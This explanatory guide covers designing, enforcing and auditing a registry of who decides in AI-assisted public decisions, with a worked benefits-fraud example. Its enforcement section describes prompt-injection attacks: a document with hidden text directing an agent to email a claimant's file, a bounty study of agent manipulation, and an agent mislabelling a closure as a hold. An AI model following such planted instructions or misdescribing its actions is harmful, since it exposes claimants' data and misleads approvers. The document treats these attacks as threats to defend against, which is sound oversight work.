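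An escalation path also fails if using it harms someone's career. After an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia in 2010, the US Mine Safety and Health Administration found that managers had intimidated miners and told them that raising safety concerns would put their jobs at risk. Nobody at the mine had made a whistleblower complaint to the agency in the four years before the explosion. A manager who saw only the lack of complaints might have thought the mine was safe. A registry should protect anyone who stops work in good faith, and its owner should investigate any team that never stops work.

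### The warnings before the Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles hit a school next to a Revolutionary Guard compound in Minab. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers dead. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

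People sometimes set warnings aside. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays a CNN report based on three people familiar with the matter. According to that report, the Pentagon's targeting platform had built-in alerts that information on Iranian targets needed to be verified again, and senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", according to CNN's account on the website of the television station KEYT. US officials neither confirmed nor denied this. The reported alerts were about the age of the information, and the reports don't mention any that identified the building as a school.

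Another warning never reached the people choosing targets. An analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, which relays the Washington Post's account of the Pentagon's investigation.

The same investigation reportedly found that some staff relied too heavily on Maven, Palantir's AI-assisted targeting system, and expected it to detect old or conflicting intelligence. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data. The Pentagon had not published its findings as of late November, so these accounts come largely from unnamed officials.

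If the accounts of the two failures are accurate, each needs a different remedy. An alert about old information should block approval until a named person rechecks the target or signs a statement accepting the risk. An analyst's note needs a recipient who must answer it, whichever system it is in. Neither remedy would work without time to check. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials said this pace left less time to complete the checks. A registry for such decisions would have to limit daily approvals to the number of targets that staff can verify.

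## Enforcing the registry and keeping it true

To enforce a registry entry, an organisation has to turn it into checks that software runs whenever a person or an AI agent tries to act. For example, if an entry sets a daily limit on approvals, the software must reject any approval over the limit. The organisation also has to keep the entry accurate, because software will go on applying a rule after staff have stopped working that way.

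### From an entry to a permission

The software must identify who is acting, so every person and every agent needs a separate account. Most organisations attach permissions to roles. A caseworker can approve suspensions because she holds the caseworker role, and she loses that power when an administrator removes the role. Fong (2018), in *Results in Workflow Resiliency*, gives the example of a budget that an account clerk prepares and an account manager reviews.

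Checking roles alone can't keep duties separate, because someone who covers for an absent manager may be both proposer and approver for a week and approve her own proposals. The software therefore has to compare the people on each case as well as their roles. Other rules require the same person to carry out two steps. *Solving the Workflow Satisfiability Problem using General Purpose Solvers* (Karapetyan and Gutin, 2021) describes a purchasing process in which whoever raises an order must also sign for the goods.

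An agent often acts for a person, sometimes through a chain of other agents. In Tallam's design, an agent can do only what every person and agent above it in the chain is allowed to do, and only while those permissions last. If a caseworker can't change the fraud threshold, no agent she uses can change it either.

Checking each action separately can miss a harmful combination. An agent may have permission to read a claimant's medical notes and to send emails, but it shouldn't send an email after reading the notes. Tallam's design therefore takes into account what the agent has already done in the same session.

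### Where to put the check

The check has to sit between the agent and the system that carries out the action. In the benefits office, a separate gateway program could hold the only password to the payment system. When an agent asks to suspend a claim, the gateway looks up the registry entry and sends the command only if the approvals are complete. An agent with its own password could stop the payments before anyone had approved the suspension.

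The agent must also be unable to edit the registry. *Agenra* (2026) presents a language for writing such rules, in which an agent can request actions but can't change the rules or issue approvals.

*Before the Tool Call* (2026) tested this kind of check by offering a $5,000 bounty to people who tried to manipulate an AI agent. Under a permissive policy, they succeeded against the model 74.6% of the time. Under a restrictive policy that software enforced before each action, a comparable group failed in all 879 attempts. By a common statistical rule of thumb, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. The success rate also doesn't measure how much legitimate work the restrictive policy would block.

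A check can block only the actions that pass through it, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains. Suppose a claimant's document contains hidden text telling the agent to email the file to a stranger. A check next to the model can read the address but may have no record that the address came from the document. If a second agent sends email by another route, that check never runs. A check at the mail server covers every email but has no information about the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) concludes that no single position is enough and recommends combining checks at different positions.

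In the same paper, human review follows an automatic refusal. The reviewer can confirm the refusal, allow the action once, or allow a narrower version. Choosing among these options is easier than answering an open-ended "allow this action?"

### Approvals that match the action

Suppose the caseworker approves "hold claim 4417 until Friday", but the agent then sends a command to close the claim. To prevent this, her approval can carry a digital signature, a code that software computes from the exact command using a key that only she controls. The gateway checks the signature against each command before sending it, and blocks the command to close the claim because the two don't match. The signature should cover the claim number, the action, the amount, the end date and the version of the registry entry.

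The wording on the approver's screen matters as much as the signature, because an agent that writes the summary she reads could describe a closure as a hold. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) addresses both problems, under the names "effect binding" and "trusted rendering". Software that the agent can't alter should turn the command into the words the approver reads.

Each approval should cover only one attempt. If the payment system crashes halfway through a suspension, nobody knows whether payments have stopped. *Agenra* counts such an attempt against the agent's limit even when the outcome is unknown. An office that did the same would have to find out what had happened before anyone approved a second attempt.

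The log should record the text on the approver's screen, the documents she opened and the version of each, her decision, and the time. To make tampering visible, the software can add to each record a code computed from the previous one, so that the later codes no longer match if someone changes an old record. The log still can't prove that she read the documents or even that she was the person at the keyboard.

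### When nobody is left who can act

Strict rules can produce a case that nobody is allowed to finish. An administrator must then either break the policy by granting someone an extra permission or stop the work by cancelling the case, according to *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems* (dos Santos and Ranise, 2017).

The workflow satisfiability problem is to determine whether an organisation can assign an eligible person to every step of a workflow without breaking a rule. Suppose a change to the fraud threshold has three steps, and a different person must do each one. Ana or Ben can propose the change, Ben or Chi can check that it is lawful, and Chi or Ana can approve it.

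| Who is at work | Proposes | Checks the law | Approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben and Chi | Ana | Ben | Chi |
| Ana, Ben and Chi | Ben | Chi | Ana |
| Ana and Chi | Ana | Chi | Nobody |

When Ana, Ben and Chi are all present, they can complete the process in two ways, but it fails if any one of them is away. When Ben is away, for example, Ana has to propose and Chi has to check, which leaves nobody to approve. The entry lists two names for every step, but each deputy already has another step to do. If each person is independently absent on 10% of days, the process fails on 27% of days.

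Ben can't solve this by delegating his legal check to Ana before his holiday, because that still leaves two people for three steps that each need a different person. The office needs a fourth person, Dev, who can fill in on any of the three steps. The process can then continue when any one person is absent. If Dev is absent as often as the others, it would fail on about 5% of days. A deputy should therefore be someone who isn't already needed for another step of the same decision.

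The process can also fail even when everyone is at work. If Ana proposes and Chi does the legal check, both have followed the rules, but neither can then approve. Before accepting Chi's check, the software should therefore confirm that someone will still be able to complete the remaining steps.

An absence that begins after someone has proposed a change is harder to plan for. Suppose Dev can only approve. If Ben proposes a change and Chi then falls ill, nobody can check the law. If Ana had proposed it, Ben could have done the check and Dev could have approved. When all four are at work, Ana should therefore make the proposal.

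A person can check the eight combinations in this example by hand, but the number grows quickly. Karapetyan and Gutin's purchasing process has six steps and eight people, which gives 8⁶, or 262,144, possible assignments before applying any rules. The general problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed assignment is easy to check, but no known method finds a valid one quickly in every large case. The problem is hard even when the only rules are that certain steps need different people.

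Registries usually avoid the worst cases because a decision has few steps. If the rules depend only on whether the same person does two steps, software can group the assignments by which steps share a person. Six steps give only 203 patterns, and the software checks whether enough eligible people are available for each one. Rules about particular people, such as one barring Ben from checking his wife's proposals, make the problem harder, but Karapetyan and Gutin found that general-purpose software can still solve most practical cases.

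Fong proved that checking whether a process survives every set of absences up to a given size, all beginning before it starts, belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe is harder than the class containing the ordinary check. But an office of ten people that wants to survive one such absence can run the ordinary check ten times, leaving out a different person each time.

### How a registry drifts from practice

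These checks depend on an accurate list of people. If the staff directory still lists a lawyer who left in May, the gateway will accept an approval from her account in June. If a council's delegation to a manager expires on 30 June and nobody updates the software, his approvals in July may be invalid.

Shared accounts undermine separation of duties. When two caseworkers use one password, nobody reading the log can tell which of them approved a suspension. The same is true when an agent uses a caseworker's login, since its actions look like hers. Duplicate accounts are also a problem, because someone with two can propose from one and approve from the other.

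The US standards institute NIST is working on this last problem. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, a project introduced in NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) may cover how to tell agents from human users and link each agent to the person it acts for. NIST is still collecting comments, so an office can't yet require vendors to meet a finished standard.

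Informal deciders are harder to find because they leave little trace in the software. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) proposes comparing five versions of the same decision right: whom people actually listen to, what the business terms mean, what the official procedure requires, what the software permits, and what happens in the world.

Shariff illustrates this with a constructed case about a company that sells consumer goods in several countries. A regional director must approve discounts above 10%. The director is new, and sales staff still take difficult deals to her predecessor. The software also lists the predecessor, so it would block the new director from approving anything. Staff approve urgent deals by phone or email and enter them in the system afterwards.

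Even the 10% limit is unclear, because Sales calculates discounts from the list price and Finance from the price after standard terms. If standard terms have already cut a $100 list price to $90, a further $9.50 off is a 9.5% discount to Sales and a 10.6% discount to Finance. An AI agent that followed the software's permissions would repeat these mistakes.

Shariff would measure the gap by comparing recorded approvers with emails and notes, analysing who communicates with whom, and interviewing staff. Combining the results would give a single score, the "DNA-Coefficient". Before anyone used the score, a business manager would confirm that the written policy was current, an engineer would confirm that the records were complete, and a compliance officer would confirm that the intended use was proportionate.

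Nobody has tested the method, though Shariff plans a pilot, and the paper gives no formula for combining the three measures. The first measure is useful on its own. If the benefits office reconstructed 200 suspensions and found that someone other than the recorded approver had decided 30 of them, its registry would be wrong about 15% of the sample. Analysing staff communications is more intrusive, and Shariff warns that in some countries it would require consulting a works council. Asking caseworkers whom they would consult about a borderline claim would be an easier way to start.

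If an office finds someone making decisions informally, it can give her the decision right or stop sending her cases. Registering her may be the better choice if staff go to her because she knows the most. Shariff also recommends tracking who sets an agent's goals, permissions and data, with oversight from outside the technology department. A registry should have a separate entry for those choices, since whoever makes them can change many decisions at once.

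### Versions, expiry dates and conflicts

Most drift comes from ordinary events, such as a resignation, so an office can handle much of it with a fixed procedure:

1. Give every version of an entry a number, a start date and the name of the person who approved it. Record that number with each decision.
2. Give every delegation and role assignment an end date. Warn the decision owner a month before, and stop accepting the person's approvals on the day.
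3. Remove a leaver's permissions the same day, using the personnel records.
4. Before changing an entry, check that the remaining people can still complete every step, including when any one of them is away.
5. Let cases already under way finish under the old version, unless the old rule was unlawful or allowed serious harm.

Changes that give someone more power need more scrutiny than changes that take it away. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes Progent, a system that narrows an agent's permissions automatically but requires separate approval to widen them. In a registry, a change's effect matters more than its wording. For example, deleting a veto holder takes power from that person but allows decisions that the veto would have stopped, so it should need a second approval.

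Entries can also contradict each other. One might require the head of claims to approve every suspension, while another, written after a fraud scandal, lets the fraud team freeze payments for 48 hours, which stops the claimant's income just as a suspension does. The office should first apply whatever the law requires. Where the law leaves a choice, the office should follow the entry with stricter requirements for stopping payments until a named senior manager settles the conflict. The manager should have a fixed deadline. If the fraud team needs an emergency power, the main entry should list it as an exception.

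An office should look for such conflicts before they affect a claim. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) mentions Margrave, a tool that verifies access rules and analyses the effects of changing them. An office without such a tool can run 20 past cases through the old and new entries and compare the results. It should also check that people can satisfy overlapping entries at the same time. For example, one entry might require the privacy officer's approval while another bars anyone who advised on a model from approving it. If the office's only privacy officer advised on the model, the office can't approve it.

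### What public registers record about people

Governments already publish registers of algorithms, which could help outsiders learn who is supposed to be involved in a decision. These registers describe systems, so human roles appear only as part of each system's description.

| Register | What it covers | What it records about human roles |
|---|---|---|
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Algorithmic tools in central government | The responsible team and senior owner, how people review the output, their training, and how to appeal |
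| Dutch Algorithm Register | Algorithms that public bodies use | A contact point and a description of human intervention |
| EU database under the AI Act | High-risk AI systems | The provider and, for public bodies, the deployer and a summary of the fundamental rights impact assessment |

The British standard comes closest to a decision-rights registry because it covers training and appeals as well as review. But a department could write "a caseworker makes the final decision" without stating that she has four minutes for each claim. The Dutch register's description of human intervention can also omit the time allowed for review. The EU database has no separate field for reviewers, though the summary of the impact assessment may mention them. None of the three has a field for veto holders or for what happens if nobody decides in time.

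The ICO's ideas about AI agents are closer to an internal registry. On 8 October 2026 it opened a call for evidence on how data protection law applies to agents. In the call document, it suggests that organisations register each agent to an owner, with a set purpose, permissions and capabilities (Legal 500, *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law*, 2026). It also recommends logs that let an organisation reconstruct what happened. The document isn't binding (Rijo, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, 2026), but the responses will inform the ICO's statutory code. The call closed on 20 November, and the ICO expects to publish guidance in spring 2027 (Malcolm, *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers reminded to meet their data*, 2026).

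Giving each agent an owner, as One NZ does, can still leave decisions without an owner, so an agent's record should link to the registry entries for the decisions it affects. The ICO wants organisations to assess the whole workflow, because a person's input at one point in a chain of automated steps isn't necessarily meaningful involvement.

The suggestion may also miss the fraud model. For this exercise, the ICO defines an agent as a system based on a large language model with access to tools and memory, according to National Law Review's *UK regulator launches call for evidence on agentic AI* (2026). A conventional scoring model wouldn't meet that definition, even though its score can stop someone's income. An office should record an owner for both kinds of system.

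### What to publish

Publishing a registry lets people complain about a missing reviewer, which they can't do if they don't know the rules require one. The Home Office's visa tool went unchallenged for years partly because nobody outside the department knew how it worked. Publication also helps the office find out when the registry no longer matches practice, since a claimant's lawyer may notice that the person who signed the letter doesn't hold the role listed in the entry.

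The case against publishing is strongest for details that help someone cheat or attack the system. Fraudsters who know a fraud threshold can stay below it. Criminals who know which manager can release payments can impersonate that manager, and named reviewers who deny people benefits may face threats at home. Few of these objections apply to publishing a reviewer's post or powers.

| Information | Who should see it |
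|---|---|
| The reviewer's post and powers, what happens if nobody decides, and how to appeal | Everyone |
| The evidence and reasons in a particular case | The person affected, with other people's private details removed |
| Names of staff | Colleagues and auditors, and the person affected where the law requires it or they need a contact |
| Fraud thresholds and security settings | The staff who need them, auditors and courts |
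| Logs of what each reviewer opened | Auditors and investigators, under rules that limit their use for monitoring staff |

Publishing job titles alone still helps an attacker a little. An office can reduce that risk with separate accounts, signed approvals and a second approver for large payments. If someone can get a payment released just by knowing the approver's job title, the approval process is too weak whether or not the registry is public.

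Someone independent still needs to read the information that a registry withholds from the public. The AI Act puts entries about police, migration and border systems in a non-public part of the EU database, which only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. A county could similarly give its auditor the full registry and publish a list of the fields it has withheld, with a reason and a review date for each. At review, the county could decide whether a field still needs protection. A fraud threshold, for example, may not need it once the office has replaced the model that used it.

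## A complete entry, worked and audited

The benefits agency in this example is invented, as are its staff, claims and figures. The agency is in an EU country and uses a model that flags 40 claims a day for suspected fraud and recommends suspending their payments.

Several choices in its registry entry come from a real failure. In 2025 Britain's tax authority, HMRC, used flight records to look for people who had moved abroad but were still receiving child benefit. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants before asking for proof of residence. By April 2026 HMRC had found 38% of them ineligible. Another 59% had either proved their eligibility or left the exercise after a check of payroll records.

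HMRC said its staff, not software, decided on the suspensions. In the pilot, experienced staff had checked payroll records before opening a case. HMRC dropped that step in the rollout because it had only temporary staff available, and no senior official was responsible for approving the change. It still estimates that the rollout saved £60 million, so the flags were worth investigating, but much of the harm came from stopping payments before investigating.

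### The entry

| Field | Entry (version 3) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Suspending a household's benefit for suspected fraud, including any "hold" that stops a payment | Staff can't avoid the rules by using another word |
| Trigger | The model flags a claim using the last 12 months of records; flags enter the queue only as fast as the caseworkers on duty can read them | HMRC's search grew from 12 months of data to five years, and it noticed only after the rollout began |
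| AI role | Recommends suspension and lists the records behind it; shows its score only after the caseworker records a first answer; can't stop a payment | A caseworker can check a bank entry but not a bare score |
| Decision owner | Ilse Maren, head of claims | HMRC's exercise had no single owner |
| Required participants | One caseworker, or two if the household includes children; the legal officer or her deputy | Two caseworkers for every claim would need 40 hours a day |
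| Veto holders | The legal officer, if a suspension would be unlawful or the claimant had no chance to reply; her silence counts as refusal | She can stop an unlawful suspension without reopening the facts |
| Consultees | The claimant, who sees the evidence and has a month to reply before any suspension | HMRC gave claimants a month when it relaunched its checks |
| Approval rule | Every required participant must agree, and two caseworkers must judge separately; any caseworker can restore a payment alone | Stopping someone's income should be harder than restoring it |
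| Time allowed | 30 minutes per caseworker for each claim; two working days to decide after the claimant's reply or deadline; two more for the legal officer, then one for her deputy | The 30 minutes comes from timing careful reviews |
| Default outcome | Payments continue, and the case goes to the next person | A backlog shouldn't cost a claimant her income |
| Escalation path | Missed deadlines: the senior caseworker or legal deputy, then Maren, who finds a substitute. Proposals to suspend an unflagged claim: the senior caseworker. Complaints: a caseworker who took no part, then the benefits tribunal | Each recipient has time, authority or independence that the sender lacks |
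| Legal basis | Section 41 of the country's (invented) Benefits Act; a person decides every case, so the agency uses no exception to Article 22 of the GDPR | Section 41 doesn't authorise automated suspensions |
| Evidence kept | The entry's version, the documents each person opened, first answers, reasons, letters, replies and times, all in searchable fields | The agency can count its mistakes |
| Review date | 1 November 2027, or before any change to the model, its data, the checks or the kind of staff who review | HMRC staff dropped the payroll check at a workshop, without a formal risk assessment |

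The default outcome and the searchable fields address a failure in New Zealand. After a 2025 law required regular eligibility checks, the social development ministry fell behind with the paperwork and wrongly suspended some people's benefits, according to News Wire's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut* (2026). The ministry could not say how many people were affected because the details were in individual files, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Another bungle over benefits*.

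Continuing to pay means losing some money to fraud, but selection for review is often weak evidence of a problem. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* cites research by the Administrative Fairness Lab in which only 21% of reviews of Universal Credit, a British benefit, found payment errors. The invented agency's model may do better, but the model's owner can't assume so.

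The legal basis field follows the reasoning in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), advice to the Dutch government on software that selects tax returns and benefit applications for checks. The regulator concluded that such selection needs no special law if any consequences begin only after meaningful human involvement. It also called for checking the software for discrimination before use and periodically afterwards.

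### Whether the hours are enough

Reviewing 40 claims a day at 30 minutes each takes 20 hours, and four caseworkers with six hours each have 24 hours. Every household with children needs another half-hour from a second caseworker, so the remaining four hours are enough for at most eight such households a day.

Testing takes time too. Each day the agency adds one planted false flag and one randomly chosen unflagged claim, which lowers the limit to six households with children. On an average day there are five, and the work takes 23.5 hours.

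If one caseworker is ill, the team has only 18 hours. The trigger field therefore limits the queue, and the remaining flags wait while payments continue. HMRC also limited its relaunch, to 50 new cases a week at first and later 100. The legal officer's time is limited too. If caseworkers propose 18 suspensions a day and she needs ten minutes for each, they take three hours of her day.

### Three cases

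The ordinary case begins on Monday 3 May 2027, when the model flags a man who lives alone. The flag is based on a monthly salary of €2,100 from a job he hasn't declared. Jana Kolar, a caseworker, finds the same job in the tax records and writes to him. He replies that he thought he had to report new work only once a year. Kolar proposes a suspension, the legal officer agrees, and the agency stops his June payment. The recorded reason is undeclared income, and the suspension doesn't settle whether he meant to deceive anyone.

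The next day the model flags a woman who has received €6,000, with an estimated 97% chance of fraud. Piet Vos, another caseworker, calls her and learns that her sister was repaying a loan. She sends a bank statement showing that the same sum left her account a year earlier, and Vos clears the claim. When he runs the model again with the statement, it still recommends suspension, but payments continue because nobody has to approve his refusal to suspend them. He sends his reason to the data team.

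In the third case, wages paid into a mother's account suggest that she has an undeclared partner. She has two children, so Kolar and Vos review the claim separately. The mother doesn't answer the agency's letter, and on 7 June both reviewers propose a suspension. The legal officer falls ill that morning. When her two days run out, the software passes the case to her deputy, who finds that the family moved in April and the letter went to their old address. The deputy refuses the suspension and the agency writes again. The family receives its June payment.

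| Record | Ordinary case | Dispute with the model | Legal officer absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry used | Version 3 | Version 3 | Version 3 |
| Flag | 3 May, undeclared salary | 4 May, €6,000 deposit | 3 May, undeclared partner |
| First answer, before the score | Kolar: suspend | Vos: unsure | Kolar: suspend; Vos: suspend |
| Evidence opened | Bank entries, tax record | Bank entries, old statement | Bank entries, claim form; deputy: address register |
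| Claimant's part | Letter 3 May, reply 18 May | Call 4 May, statement 5 May | Letter 4 May, no reply |
| Caseworkers' decision | Suspend, 19 May | Continue, 5 May: repaid loan | Both suspend, 7 June |
| Legal decision | Agreed, 20 May | None needed | Officer: no answer by 9 June; deputy: refused, 10 June, wrong address |
| Minutes spent | Kolar 29, legal officer 6 | Vos 34 | Kolar 31, Vos 27, deputy 12 |
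| Result | June payment stopped | Payments continued | Payments continued; new reply date 12 July |

### Auditing the decisions

An auditor examines a quarter with 60 working days and 2,400 flags. She starts with the payment system, because a suspension that bypassed the registry would not appear in the registry's own records. The registry lists 1,043 suspensions, but the payment system lists 1,044.

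The extra one is a case in which staff did not respect a veto. The legal officer refused 37 proposals, and payments continued in 36 of those cases. In the other, a clerk later stopped the payment by entering an "address check". The agency has to restore the money and prevent staff from using address checks to bypass a veto.

Next she checks who took part. Every suspension in the registry has a decision from a caseworker and a lawyer, but the entry requires two caseworkers for households with children, and in nine of those households only one reviewed the claim. Each family had a baby after applying, and the software was still using the original form. Those nine suspensions are invalid under the entry, even if the suspicions were right. The agency should restore the payments, have two caseworkers review the claims, and take the number of children from the current population register.

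For evidence, she compares the documents behind each flag with those the caseworker opened. In 61 suspensions, about 6%, the caseworker signed without opening the documents behind the flag. The recorded minutes wouldn't have revealed this, because they include time when a file is open but nobody is reading it, such as over lunch.

She then checks the hours day by day. On 12 days a caseworker was absent but all 40 flags still entered the queue, because a supervisor had switched off the limit to clear a backlog. Counting the 40 flags, five second readings, one planted flag and one unflagged claim, the three remaining caseworkers had 47 reviews to do in a combined 18 hours, or about 23 minutes each, which did not show up in the quarterly average.

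A low number of complaints would not have been reassuring. HMRC had compensated only 51 people by April 2026, although 14,156 claimants had proved eligible or left the exercise after the payroll check. Telephone calls were an earlier warning sign. Weekly calls rose from 4% of open cases in mid-September 2025 to 13% two weeks later, but HMRC kept opening new cases until the end of October.

The auditor also interviews caseworkers privately. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes a Polish employment service whose handbook told staff that the system recorded every change they made. Staff rarely went against the algorithm because they feared punishment. The invented agency's log could have the same effect, so she asks what happened to the last person who cleared a claim that proved fraudulent.

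### What 45 out of 60 can establish

Over the quarter the agency planted 60 false flags in claims from single adults, using test files that couldn't affect a real payment. Caseworkers caught 45 of them, or 75%, which was below the agency's 80% target.

If *p* is the share caught, *n* the number of tests and *z* = 1.96, NIST's *Confidence intervals* gives the limits of a 95% interval as

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* · √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

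With *p* = 0.75 and *n* = 60, the interval runs from about 63% to 84%. The lower limit would have to be at least 80% to show that the caseworkers meet the target. The result doesn't prove that they fall short either, because a team with a true catch rate of 80% would catch 45 or fewer of the 60 about one time in five.

The test was also too small to be fair to a good team. The lower limit exceeds 80% only if caseworkers catch at least 55 of the 60, and a team with a true catch rate of 85% would do that about one time in ten.

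Even this interval is too narrow if many of the planted flags are alike, since a caseworker who misses one will tend to miss the others. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* adapts the method by replacing *n* with an effective sample size. If the 60 flags were equivalent to only 30 independent ones, the interval would widen to between 57% and 87%.

The results are more informative when the auditor separates them by the mistake behind each flag:

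| Mistake behind the planted flag | Caught |
|---|---|
| A repaid loan counted as income | 14 of 15 |
| An old salary record | 13 of 15 |
| An outdated address | 12 of 15 |
| A bank account belonging to someone with the same name | 6 of 15 |

For the wrong bank accounts, the interval runs from about 20% to 64%, entirely below the target. Looking at the worst of four groups makes a low score more likely by chance, but if caseworkers really caught 80% of each kind, the chance of any group scoring six or fewer would be about 0.3%.

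The overall catch rate also depends on what causes the false flags. If wrong accounts caused half of the model's real false flags instead of a quarter, caseworkers with the same catch rate for each cause would catch about 63%, not 75%.

### What the agency should change

If the true catch rate is 75%, more testing alone will only confirm that it is too low. The agency should first fix the screen, which shows the account holder's name but not the date of birth. Software can compare the dates of birth before anyone sees a flag, much as HMRC restored its payroll check before contacting claimants again.

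Until the agency has shown that this works, a second caseworker should read every flag that relies on a bank account. Cutting the daily limit from 40 flags to 32 would free four hours, enough for eight second readings. Eight claims a day, some of them fraudulent, would then wait longer, so Maren has to choose between accepting that delay and hiring a fifth caseworker.

The agency can then plan a test large enough to settle the question. The formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives how large a sample is needed to show that a team's rate exceeds 80%, with a 5% risk of passing a team whose true rate is only 80% and a 10% risk of failing one whose true rate is the assumed rate.

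| True catch rate after the changes | Planted flags needed | Time at two a day |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 119 | About three months |
| 85% | 518 | About a year |

The agency should fix the number in advance and complete the test. If it checked the result every week and stopped at the first pass, it would be more likely to pass by luck. It also should not lower the target to 75% now that it has seen the score. The next test should include households with children, because this one didn't measure how well two caseworkers do together.

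### A checklist for an outside auditor

This checklist draws on the audit toolkit in the ICO's *Human review* and on the failures at HMRC. It covers the people who make the decisions. To examine the model as well, an auditor can use the audit catalogue in the Bundesrechnungshof's *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, which five national audit offices wrote together. If the answer to question 3, 4, 8 or 9 reveals an improper suspension, the agency should restore the payment before the audit continues.

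| Question | What to examine |
|---|---|
| 1. Does one named person own the decision, including its staffing? | The entry, and the approval for each change to it |
| 2. Do the model, its data and the checks match the entry? | Current settings, compared with the entry |
| 3. Does every stopped payment have a registry record? | The payment system's full list |
| 4. Did every required person take part? | Signatures, compared with staff and household records on that date |
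| 5. Did they open the evidence before deciding? | Document logs, separately for suspensions and refusals |
| 6. Did they have enough time? | Hours and reviews for each day, including days with absences |
| 7. Can they refuse without being punished? | Private interviews, targets and appraisals |
| 8. Did payments continue after every refusal and veto? | Each refusal, traced through the payment system |
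| 9. Did payments continue after every missed deadline? | All expired cases, and a test with the legal officer away |
| 10. Did claimants see the evidence and have time to answer? | Letters, addresses, returned post and call volumes |
| 11. Did the agency write its test plan before testing? | The dated plan, with its sampling method, sample size, target and tolerance |
| 12. Do reviewers catch false flags without clearing real fraud? | Results for both errors, with intervals and by kind of mistake |
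| 13. Does any group face more wrongful suspensions? | Outcomes by group, for the model and the reviewers separately |
| 14. Can staff handle claims without the model? | The fallback plan, and the date of its last trial |
| 15. Did senior managers see the results and act on them? | Reports, decisions and completed repairs |
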